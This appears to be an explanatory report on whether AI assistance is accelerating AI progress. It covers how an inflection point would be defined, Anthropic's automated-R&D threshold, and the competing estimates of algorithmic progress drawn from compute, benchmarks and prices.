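# Is AI speeding up its own development? Measuring algorithmic progress and testing for an inflection point

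## What an inflection point would be, and which quantities could show it

AI companies increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. The models write code, run experiments and sometimes propose research ideas, a practice that people in the field call AI R&D automation. The thought behind it is old. In 1964 the early computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first machine smarter than a person would set off an "intelligence explosion". The question in 2026 is narrower and, at least in principle, measurable: has the help that AI now gives raised the pace at which AI improves? An inflection point, in this debate, is a lasting rise in that pace. (Mathematicians use the term more strictly, for the point where a curve stops bending one way and starts bending the other.)

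Well-informed people disagree about how to interpret the use of AI in AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that brought together staff of leading AI companies, officials, academics and forecasters. According to the report, some observers see what looks like the early stages of Good's loop, while others see a change about as dramatic as the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

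### How a company builds a model, and where AI helps

A new model starts as a collection of ideas, such as a different way of filtering the training data or a change to the network's design. Researchers test each idea on small models, where a failed experiment uses little compute, and keep the ones that seem to help. The company then combines those ideas in one large training run, in which a network learns from a huge amount of text and other data. In the next stage, post-training, the company trains the model further to follow instructions, reason through problems and carry out tasks. Finally, the staff evaluate the model and use what they learn to develop the next round of ideas.

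Toner and colleagues divide this labour between research engineers, who write code, fix bugs, monitor experiments and assemble datasets, and research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas get computing power. AI has advanced most in the engineering work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of its newly merged code as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Claude can also match or outperform a skilled person at carrying out a small, well-specified experiment.

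Claude has also diagnosed faults in training. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours, a task Anthropic estimates would normally take two to three days. For post-training, an employee of one AI company told the workshop about using internal tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises and receives a score. Models now also filter training data and grade other models' answers on a massive scale.

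People still mostly decide what AI research to do. The *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute in November 2026 describes AI systems that propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

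To measure how much of its research AI does, Anthropic rates tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* (2026) that Claude "led" 26% of the work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. No measured area had reached AL5. Anthropic did the rating itself, and the figure measures who does the work rather than how fast the models improve.

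### The quantities

A company can train a better model by using more computation or by using it more efficiently. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. *Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability. If a certain test score took 10²⁵ FLOP last year and takes a quarter of that now, algorithmic progress was 4× over the year. The name is a little misleading because it also includes gains from better data, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, calls it software progress.

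An improvement's *compute multiplier* is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same result. A data filter that halves the compute needed has a multiplier of 2. *Effective compute* is training compute times all the multipliers gained since some reference date. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP that benefits from two improvements, with multipliers of 2 and 1.5, has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because training an equally good model with the old methods would have taken that much compute. This arithmetic assumes that a multiplier is the same for small runs and large ones.

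Researchers discover multipliers through trials, which use *experiment compute*, separate from the compute for the final run. Two hundred trial runs of 10²² FLOP each total 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company needs chips for those trials however fast its researchers work.

Outsiders often do not know how much compute went into a model, so they also look at what models can do. A single benchmark rarely stays useful for long. On SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, scores rose from the low single digits to near the ceiling in two years. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. If a company's best model rises from 140 to 155 on such a scale in a year, double that pace would be a gain of 30 points in a year.

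*Time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes with a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. A time horizon means little without its success rate. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at roughly 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (December 2025).

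### Three claims that people run together

The claim that AI is speeding up its own development may mean that researchers work faster, that models improve faster, or that improvements in models lead to further improvements. People often cite evidence for one as evidence for another.

The easiest claim to support is that researchers work faster. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. The company also points to two "inflection points" in its chart of code per engineer, in 2025 and 2026. Those are bends in engineers' output, and the models could have kept improving at the old rate throughout.

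Researchers can speed up a great deal while models improve only slightly faster. They still have to test their ideas, which takes compute, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Each new compute multiplier also tends to take more work to find than the one before. Conversely, a company that buys chips faster than before could see its models improve faster without any help from AI.

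Improvement feeds on itself only if better models speed up research, the faster research produces still better models sooner, and those models speed up research again. A company whose rate of progress doubled once and then held steady would have had an inflection point without a runaway loop.

People use "recursive self-improvement" in different senses, which tends to blur these distinctions. The AI Security Institute uses it to mean full automation, with no need for human intervention. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) found that some companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others count only a fully autonomous process. In the same article, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun observes that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, since people have long used one generation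 of models to help write the code for the next. That is true under the loose definition, but it doesn't show how fast models are improving. In October 2026, Sarma and colleagues considered it established that AI automates significant parts of AI research, but unclear how much this accelerates anything.

### Steep curves, jumps and changes of rate

Suppose a company's effective compute starts at 1 and triples every year. The table uses invented figures to compare that steady growth with two alternatives. In one, effective compute jumps once in year 3, then grows at the old rate again. In the other, the growth rate changes permanently in year 3. Each year's growth factor is in brackets.

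| Year | Steady growth | Single jump | Lasting change of rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 (×3) | 3 (×3) | 3 (×3) |
| 2 | 9 (×3) | 9 (×3) | 9 (×3) |
| 3 | 27 (×3) | 81 (×9) | 81 (×9) |
| 4 | 81 (×3) | 243 (×3) | 729 (×9) |
| 5 | 243 (×3) | 729 (×3) | 6,561 (×9) |

Steady growth has no inflection, but on an ordinary chart any exponential looks flat and then suddenly steep. The company adds 162 units in year 5, about twice what it added in the previous four years combined. The apparent corner moves to the right as the chart gets longer. On a logarithmic chart, where equal distances stand for equal factors, the same figures make a straight line. Testing for an inflection therefore means checking whether the growth factors change, because a steep curve alone is not evidence of one.

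The jump and the change of rate both put the company one year ahead of the steady path in year 3, so nobody could tell them apart from the numbers up to that point. After the jump, the company stays one year ahead, but with the change of rate its lead grows to two years in year 4 and three in year 5. Real models arrive at irregular intervals and their scores are noisy, so telling the two apart takes more than one extra data point, and usually a statistical test.

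This ambiguity has already arisen with real models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at publicly released models could make a case for a single step at Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model of spring 2026, with the rate otherwise unchanged. He thinks that case fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

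An overall growth rate can also rise without any of its parts speeding up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annualised 8× in 2026 to date, although the line looks fairly straight on a logarithmic chart. Much of the rise came from Anthropic's increasing share of the total, because Anthropic had been growing at 10× a year and OpenAI at 3–4×. A chart of the industry's best model could bend in the same way if a faster-improving company took the lead.

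### The claim in testable form

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, contains a definition that one can try to apply. The version of 8 July sets a threshold for automated R&D that Anthropic's models can cross in either of two ways. The first is to become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which is the inflection claim and has two parts, one about rate and one about cause.

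To meet the threshold's rate condition, Anthropic must observe or expect aggregate AI capabilities to progress twice as fast as they would without significant AI contributions to the research. It compares this progress with both the rate it would have expected without those contributions and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. To meet the cause condition, it must be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, rather than to more staff, more compute or higher general productivity, such that progress would probably accelerate even more if the trend continued. In November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it.

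Doubling a rate of exponential growth means squaring the yearly factor. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3× in a baseline year, so effective compute grows 9×. At double that rate, effective compute grows 81× in one year, as much as in two baseline years. If compute still grows 3×, algorithmic efficiency must grow 27×, so doubling the overall rate requires three baseline years of algorithmic progress in one.

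Applying the half about rate requires a capability scale that means the same thing from year to year, scores for both released and unreleased models, and a baseline. The choice of baseline can change the result. Suppose a company averaged 10 points a year on its index before AI contributed much, but 14 points a year over its best three generations. The bar is then 28 points a year, which is double its best rate, rather than 20, which is double its average.

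Somebody also has to decide when AI contributions became significant, because the policy gives no date. Anthropic's code records suggest early 2025, since output per engineer had been flat for the previous four years. Choosing a later date would include some AI-assisted work in the baseline, and if that help had already raised the pace, a doubling would be harder to reach.

The result also depends on the choice of measurement, even within one benchmark. Anthropic wrote that time horizons had gone from doubling every seven months to doubling roughly every four. That is a change from about 3.3× a year to 8×, or 1.75 times as many doublings per year, which is below the threshold. The essay *METR Time Horizons* described a change from about 3× a year before 2024 to about 10×, or slightly more than twice as many doublings per year, which is above it.

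The same essay shows why the half about cause is needed. It predicted that the fast growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of compute spending. A company can multiply its spending on something very quickly only while that item is a small part of its budget. If a doubling in the rate of progress comes from this kind of spending growth, the models really have improved twice as fast, but automation may have played no part.

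So anyone judging this has to know how training compute, experiment compute and headcount grew over the same period, and then estimate how fast the models would have improved without AI help, which nobody can observe. The companies hold most of the records. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on the share of research that is automated, the compute used for AI-directed experiments, or how far improvements trace back to AI-generated ideas. Anthropic requires only that the attribution be plausible, which is a fairly low standard of proof, but the added condition about further acceleration makes the test more demanding.

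Anthropic has had to revise the wording of its threshold twice to clarify it. In April, it explained that readers could have taken an earlier version to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, when it meant a doubling of the rate of progress in capabilities (Anthropic, 2026). The July revision addressed a case in which AI doubles the pace of progress compared with a world without it, but the trend does not bend. This would happen if progress would have dropped from 10 points a year to 5 as other sources of improvement diminished, but AI tools kept it at 10. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the trend might well just continue, with the slowdown from other causes still offsetting the help from AI. It wants the threshold to catch the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

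## Estimating algorithmic progress from past models

To tell whether the pace of algorithmic progress has doubled, researchers need to know the earlier pace. They estimate it from existing models, for which they need the release date, the amount of training compute, and a measure of capability.

Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so the effects of the two are hard to separate, and the compute figures are often missing. Researchers have tried several ways around these problems, and their estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3× to about 60× a year.

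### The historical baseline

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a halving time of about eight months for 2012 to 2023, and most discussions start from this figure. The paper uses test results from more than 400 language models, about 231 of which had all the necessary details. In the tests, a model reads Wikipedia articles or passages from the Penn Treebank, an older collection, and assigns probabilities to what comes next. Its *loss* is low when it gives a high probability to the words that actually follow.

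They then fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−gt) + (B / D^β) × e^(−ht)

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D the amount of training data, and t the time in years since some reference date. A model's loss is the sum of a floor that no model can get below, an error from the model's limited size, and an error from its limited data. Without the two e terms, the formula is a scaling law from 2022 that relates loss to size and data. The e terms represent algorithmic progress by making each error shrink by a fixed percentage every year, at rates g and h, even if N and D stay the same.

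An example with invented values shows how to convert g and h into an equivalent gain in compute. Suppose α and β are both 0.1, and g and h are both 0.05. Better methods then cut both the size error and the data error by about 5% in a year. To match those cuts with the old methods, a developer would need a model e^(0.05/0.1) = 1.65 times as large and 1.65 times as much data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the year's progress is equivalent to having 1.65 × 1.65 = 2.7 times the compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.3 months.

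The real fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5–14.3 months. Ho and colleagues had tested about 90 versions of the formula on how well each predicted models left out of the fit. When they pooled the ten best versions, the halving time changed little, to 7.8 months, but the interval widened to 1.5–17.6 months, so a good part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of formula.

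Halving every 8 months means 1.5 halvings a year, so the historical baseline is about 2.8× a year (2^1.5). The ends of the interval, rounded to 5 and 14 months, correspond to 5.3× and 1.8× a year. Double the central pace would be a halving every 4 months, or 8× a year.

An interval that wide makes an inflection hard to detect. Suppose algorithmic progress today were measured at 4× a year. The pace would have more than doubled if the historical rate was 1.8×, but slowed if it was 5.3×.

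As in Anthropic's example, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress alone would not double the overall pace. Training compute grew about 4× a year over the same era, so effective compute grew about 11× a year. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would raise it to 8× a year, and effective compute would then grow 32× a year. On a log scale, that is about 1.4 times the old pace.

Ho and colleagues looked for an acceleration in their data. They let the rate of progress differ before and after a cutoff year, and tried cutoffs from 2016 to 2020. Estimated progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They concluded that they had no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up and too little data to rule out a weaker one. The method needs many models spread over many years, so it can provide a baseline but can't show whether the rate of progress in 2026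 differed from the rate in 2025.

Progress within those years was probably uneven, too. The transformer, the 2017 network design used in most language models today, was by itself equivalent to about a 7.2× increase in compute (95% interval 3.3× to 45.7×), or nearly two years of average progress. Because the formula assumes a steady yearly rate, it spreads such a gain over the years before and after it.

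Another assumption may matter more. The formula treats all developers as having equally good methods on a given date, which is plainly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

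### A broader measure of capability

Predicting Wikipedia text is a narrow skill, and the 2024 study covered only pre-training, the large run on text that precedes post-training. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a much wider set of tests to build the capability scale behind the ECI. They then used this scale to estimate algorithmic progress and look for accelerations.

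Old and new models seldom have scores on the same benchmarks, which makes them hard to compare directly. But if the benchmarks taken by different models overlap enough, the scores can be used to estimate both how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. Ho, Denain and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty. The model scores 50% when the two are equal, and its score follows an S-shaped curve, rising towards 100% as capability exceeds difficulty and falling towards 0% as difficulty exceeds capability.

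On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the researchers can compare capability with both afterwards. The published ECI is a rescaled version of this measure, although Epoch AI switched it to a Bayesian statistical model in November 2026.

The next formula connects capability to compute:

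C = k × log F + b

F is training compute and log is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of compute raises capability by the same amount, set by k. The remaining term, b, is the model's algorithmic quality, which covers everything that makes it better or worse than expected from its compute alone. A model with a higher b needs less compute to reach the same C.

k is hard to estimate because compute and algorithmic quality have been rising together. To separate them, Ho, Denain and colleagues used Meta's LLaMA families. Meta trained the models in each family at several sizes with the same methods and data, so b should be the same within a family and any difference in capability should come from compute. Three families of four models each gave an average k of 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability.

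Once k is fixed, b is the part of each model's capability that its compute doesn't explain. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168) = 5.9 times as much compute. The paper's central estimate is therefore about 6× a year, and double that pace would be 36× a year. At fixed compute, capability would rise by about 0.3 a year, a little over half of the 0.55 a year that the leading models gained.

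The estimate changes a lot with the family that supplies k. The last two columns of the table give the yearly fall in required compute, with 95% intervals, measured either across the most capable models at each date or across those with the highest algorithmic quality. (A company can take the lead with middling methods and a huge training run, so these are often different models.)

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Most capable models | Highest algorithmic quality |
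|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10) | 8× (6–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10) | 4× (3–6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50) | 30× (20–40) |

LLaMA 3.1 is the outlier because extra compute improved capability less in that family than in the others. If compute has less effect, better methods must account for more of the observed improvement, and matching them would take a larger multiple of compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figures but could not find a good reason to drop them. Their full range is therefore 1× to 50× a year for the most capable models. For the models with the best algorithmic quality, the central estimate is 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×.

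The estimate leaves out distilled models, which learn partly from a larger model's output, because F doesn't include the compute that went into the larger model. Including them, along with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, made little difference, giving about 5× a year. The weak point is that k is estimated from twelve models from one company but applied to all developers.

### The least compute that will do

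Researchers can avoid estimating k by choosing a level of capability, listing the models that reach it, and measuring how fast the smallest training run among them shrinks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper estimated a rate of 16× to 60× a year for models from 2023 to 2025.

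The full post takes its compute figures from Epoch AI and its capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. It sets a threshold every five points on the index. In the main dataset, 31 models reached the threshold of 30. Five of them were on the efficiency frontier, meaning each used less training compute than any earlier model that scored 30 or more. These five came out between December 2024 and September 2025. A line fitted to them shows the training compute needed to reach 30 falling by 16.6× a year.

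Other thresholds gave very different slopes. At 45 points the compute requirement fell about 30,000× a year. At 50 points it fell 2.1× a year, but that line joins just two models released five weeks apart. Several lines cover less than a year, so their yearly rates are partly extrapolated. The median slope is 16× a year. The 60× figure is an average on a logarithmic scale, weighted by how much the author trusts each threshold. Ho, Denain and colleagues had tried much the same method in an appendix, as the post notes, and thought it quite unreliable. Their estimates ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median around 10×.

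Still, progress has been very fast in individual cases. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model did better on the benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the training compute, a pace that would cut compute about 40× in a year. It was also more expensive to run, because it produces far more text to reach an answer.

MIRI estimates *catch-up* progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls once somebody has reached it. A follower knows that the capability is reachable, may have read how the leader reached it, and can train on the output of models that already have it. None of this helps the leader reach the next level. A high catch-up rate matters a great deal for how quickly dangerous capabilities spread, but it may well overstate how quickly better methods improve the best models, which is what the inflection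 claim is about.

In the comments on the post, a critic objected that the result depended on a few inefficient models. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 had used so much compute for their capabilities, the critic argued, that almost any later model that matched them would look like a breakthrough. A rerun without the two lowered the weighted average from 60× to 44× and left the median at 16×. The critic withdrew the objection but preferred the median, because removing only two data points had changed the average so much.

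The critic's other objections have held up better. Later developers know which benchmarks people care about and can tune their models to them, and test questions leak into training data over time. Reasoning models cause a deeper problem because they reach high scores after modest training runs partly by working through each question at length before answering. This uses more compute per question, which MIRI's figures leave out. The figures also generally leave out post-training compute, though MIRI thinks this was under 10% of pre-training compute for the vast majority of the models.

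The two sides ended up fairly close. The post's overall estimate, after weighing other evidence, is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The critic forecast a fall of about 13× over the following year for one capability level, and agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up progress.

### Falling prices

Developers have to publish their prices, even though they may not disclose their training compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked how fast the price of a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. For each model, it multiplied the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) needed for a benchmark by the lowest price anyone charged per token. Comparing only the price per token can make a reasoning model look cheap even though it uses a great many tokens.

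They then fitted the logarithm of that price to both the score and the date, to isolate how much cheaper the same score becomes each year. The price fell 5.3× a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, and 11.7× on problems modelled on the AIME mathematics competition. On SWE-bench Verified the estimate was 4.7×, but with only 13 data points the 90% interval ran from 0.7×, which would mean prices rose, to 32×.

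Prices depend on profit margins and hardware costs as well as algorithms. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and offer as a service, so competition should keep prices near the cost of computing. Those prices fell 4.6× a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7× a year on the mathematics problems. Hardware of a given performance was also getting 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Their figure of about 3× a year comes from dividing by that factor, which leaves 3.2× and 3.3×, with 90% intervals of roughly 1.5× to 7× and 1.4× to 8×.

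The adjusted figure depends heavily on which models are included. Those fits use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. When Gundlach and colleagues used every open-weight model in their data, the figure dropped to 1.9× for mathematics and 0.85× for GPQA Diamond, and the latter would mean no progress. They argue, reasonably, that models off the frontier often serve other purposes, such as speed, so their prices on these benchmarks aren't a fair test.

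Prices reflect the compute needed to run a model, whereas the algorithmic progress discussed so far concerns the compute needed to train one. A drop in one doesn't correspond to a fixed drop in the other. Suppose a new model matches an old one at a third of the size, and so costs a third as much to run. If it also needed only a third of the data, its training compute fell 9×, since training compute depends on size times data. If the developer made up for the smaller size by training on three times as much data, training compute didn't fall at all.

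So the similarity between this 3× and the historical 2.8× is weaker support than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists both figures alongside a third, about 4× a year, from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The three are close, but Amodei's is a guess, and of the other two, one measures training compute for text prediction and the other measures running costs.

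In September 2026, Roodman and Bye reported a much faster fall in price in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell about 47% a quarter, which compounds to their headline figure of 13× a year. The fall was slower for game-based puzzles, at 7–10× a year, and faster for mathematics, at 16–19×. In one case, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question in early 2025, and under 18 months later the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004. That is a 725-fold drop, or around 80× a year.

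The 13× reflects the prices customers pay, and better algorithms explain only part of it. Removing the same 30% annual fall in hardware costs would leave about 9×, which also includes the effects of changing profit margins and competition. Nils Lehr, commenting on the article, suggested that investors may also be subsidising users, since AI companies sell at a loss.

Roodman and Bye also found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a level of performance, at 75× a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7× two years later. They suggest that a company can charge a premium until rivals catch up. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with prices falling 31× a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7× in the lowest. A comparison of two periods would have to use performance levels of the same age, because a sample with more newly reached levels would show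 faster price declines, which could be mistaken for an inflection.

Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running record-setting models is rising 3× to 18× a year, because those models are larger and reason at greater length. When they held price fixed, GPQA Diamond scores among the cost-efficient models improved only about half as fast as when they didn't. Some of the improvement on such a benchmark that looks like better training therefore comes from spending more on each answer.

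### How the estimates compare

Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's newsletter, is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 10× a year when post-training is included. His 80% interval runs from 2× to 50×, and he warns that the numbers could change from one day to the next. His evidence includes a simple comparison of two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3. They used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies an improvement of 2–5× a year.

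There seems to be good evidence for progress of several times a year, but not for a precise baseline. A high rate also doesn't necessarily mean a steady supply of new ideas, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains to a couple of changes.

A claim that progress has sped up has to use the same method to measure the pace before and after the change. Suppose a company reported algorithmic progress of 8× a year, measured on a broad capability scale. That would be double the historical pace of 2.8× a year, but only about 16% faster than the pace of 6× a year that Ho, Denain and colleagues got from a broad scale, a difference far inside the margin of error.

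| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Yearly fall | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss on text prediction | 2.8× in training compute (1.8–5.3) | 2012–2023 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability estimated from 38 benchmarks | About 6× in training compute (1–50) | Models up to 2025 |
| MIRI | A minimum score on a ten-benchmark index | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted average) in training compute | 2023–2025 |
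| Gundlach and colleagues | Score on one benchmark, with adjustments for hardware prices and competition | About 3× in the compute to run a model | April 2024 – November 2025 |
| Roodman and Bye | Score on one benchmark | 13× in price | 2023–2026 |

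## Why the efficiency figures can mislead

Most estimates of algorithmic progress count whatever improvement training compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that economists estimate productivity growth in much the same way, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. Any mistake about compute or capability therefore distorts the figure for algorithmic progress.

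A constant error in the measured growth rate has little effect on a test for an inflection. If a method makes the growth rate look 50% too high every year, comparing two years still shows whether growth sped up. Errors that grow or shrink over time are more serious, because they can create a false bend in the trend or hide a real one.

### Gains that grow with scale

Calculations of effective compute assume that a compute multiplier is the same for small and large training runs. Hans Gundlach, who also led the study of falling prices, tested this assumption with colleagues in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much each swap changed the compute needed to reach a fixed loss.

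Most of the components made little difference. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal signals at a steady size. AdamW, a popular rule for adjusting the parameters during training, gave a 1.67× gain over a simpler rule, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×. The choice of learning rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted that a modern Transformer was 21.7× as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that reads text one word at a time, but it was only 7.9× as efficient. Gundlach's team then added published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, bringing the total to about 76×. The historical estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues amounts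 to about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

To look for the rest, the team trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. As compute C increased, the part of the loss above the floor fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for modern Transformers. To match the loss a Transformer reaches with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's multiplier is the ratio of the two, so it grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase in compute. An older-style Transformer, without four of the changes made since 2017, had an exponent of 0.089, so the benefit of those changes hardly depends on scale.

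The team found one other gain that grows with scale, which came from correcting a mistake in how developers divided compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published influential scaling laws that advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues used a model called Chinchilla to show that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two rules work about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP. By the team's formula, the newer rule gives a gain of 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 7× at 10²³.

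For a 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the fitted curves give efficiency gains of 352× from the move from LSTMs to early Transformers, 3.7× from the Chinchilla rebalancing, and 2.6× from everything else. The combined gain is about 3,360×. The first two gains depend on the amount of training compute, and they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

A hypothetical example shows how this could look like an inflection point. Suppose a new method's efficiency multiplier over the old one is (C/10¹⁸)^0.2, where C is compute in FLOP. The multiplier is 100^0.2, or 2.5×, at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1,000,000^0.2, or 16×, at 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that adopted the method and then did no further research would still seem to make algorithmic progress as long as its compute budget grew. If the budget grew 4× a year, the apparent progress would be 4^0.2, or 1.32× a year. If budget growth then rose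 to 16× a year, the apparent progress would rise to 1.74× a year, double the old rate on a logarithmic scale. Conversely, a slowdown in compute growth could hide a real acceleration in research.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example, a model in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. Once A exceeds T, capability is T². The usual way to isolate algorithmic progress is to divide capability by training compute, which in this case gives T. A chart of "algorithmic progress" would then be identical to a chart of training compute.

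The evidence for scale dependence is good, but the exact numbers are uncertain. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, and the 2023 figures extrapolate the fitted curves by almost five orders of magnitude. The total gain is estimated at 3,360×, but changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives a range of 485× to 35,860×. The same two algorithmic changes still account for most of the gain across that range. Other changes may also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts grows with compute instead of staying at 2×. One estimates a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP, and the other 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP.

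### The method used for comparison

An efficiency multiplier compares a new method with an older one, and when gains depend on scale, the choice of older method can determine the result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in training compute, which increases from each model to the next. Their efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at 2× relative to an ordinary Transformer, which is a growth rate of zero.

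Using an old reference method makes progress look fast in every period, which is tolerable when testing for an inflection point. Changing the reference partway through is worse because it can create a false inflection point. If a company switched its reference from an LSTM to a recent Transformer, its progress would appear to slow abruptly, and the opposite switch would make it appear to speed up.

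Measured progress also depends on the size of the training run. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithmic progress over the whole decade may have been only about 20×. Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, would give 32× over ten years. A university lab and a leading AI company could therefore measure very different rates of progress from the same inventions.

### Better data and stronger teachers

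The blogger Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the measured gains came from better training data, although he saw signs that new algorithms had begun to contribute more than in 2022–2024. The usual definition of algorithmic progress includes better data, so it belongs in the measurements. But how much of the gain came from data affects how well a measurement applies to the largest models and how we should explain any acceleration.

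Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better datasets with those from better recipes for building models. They took one published recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0, while updating the recipe improved it by a factor of 3.7.

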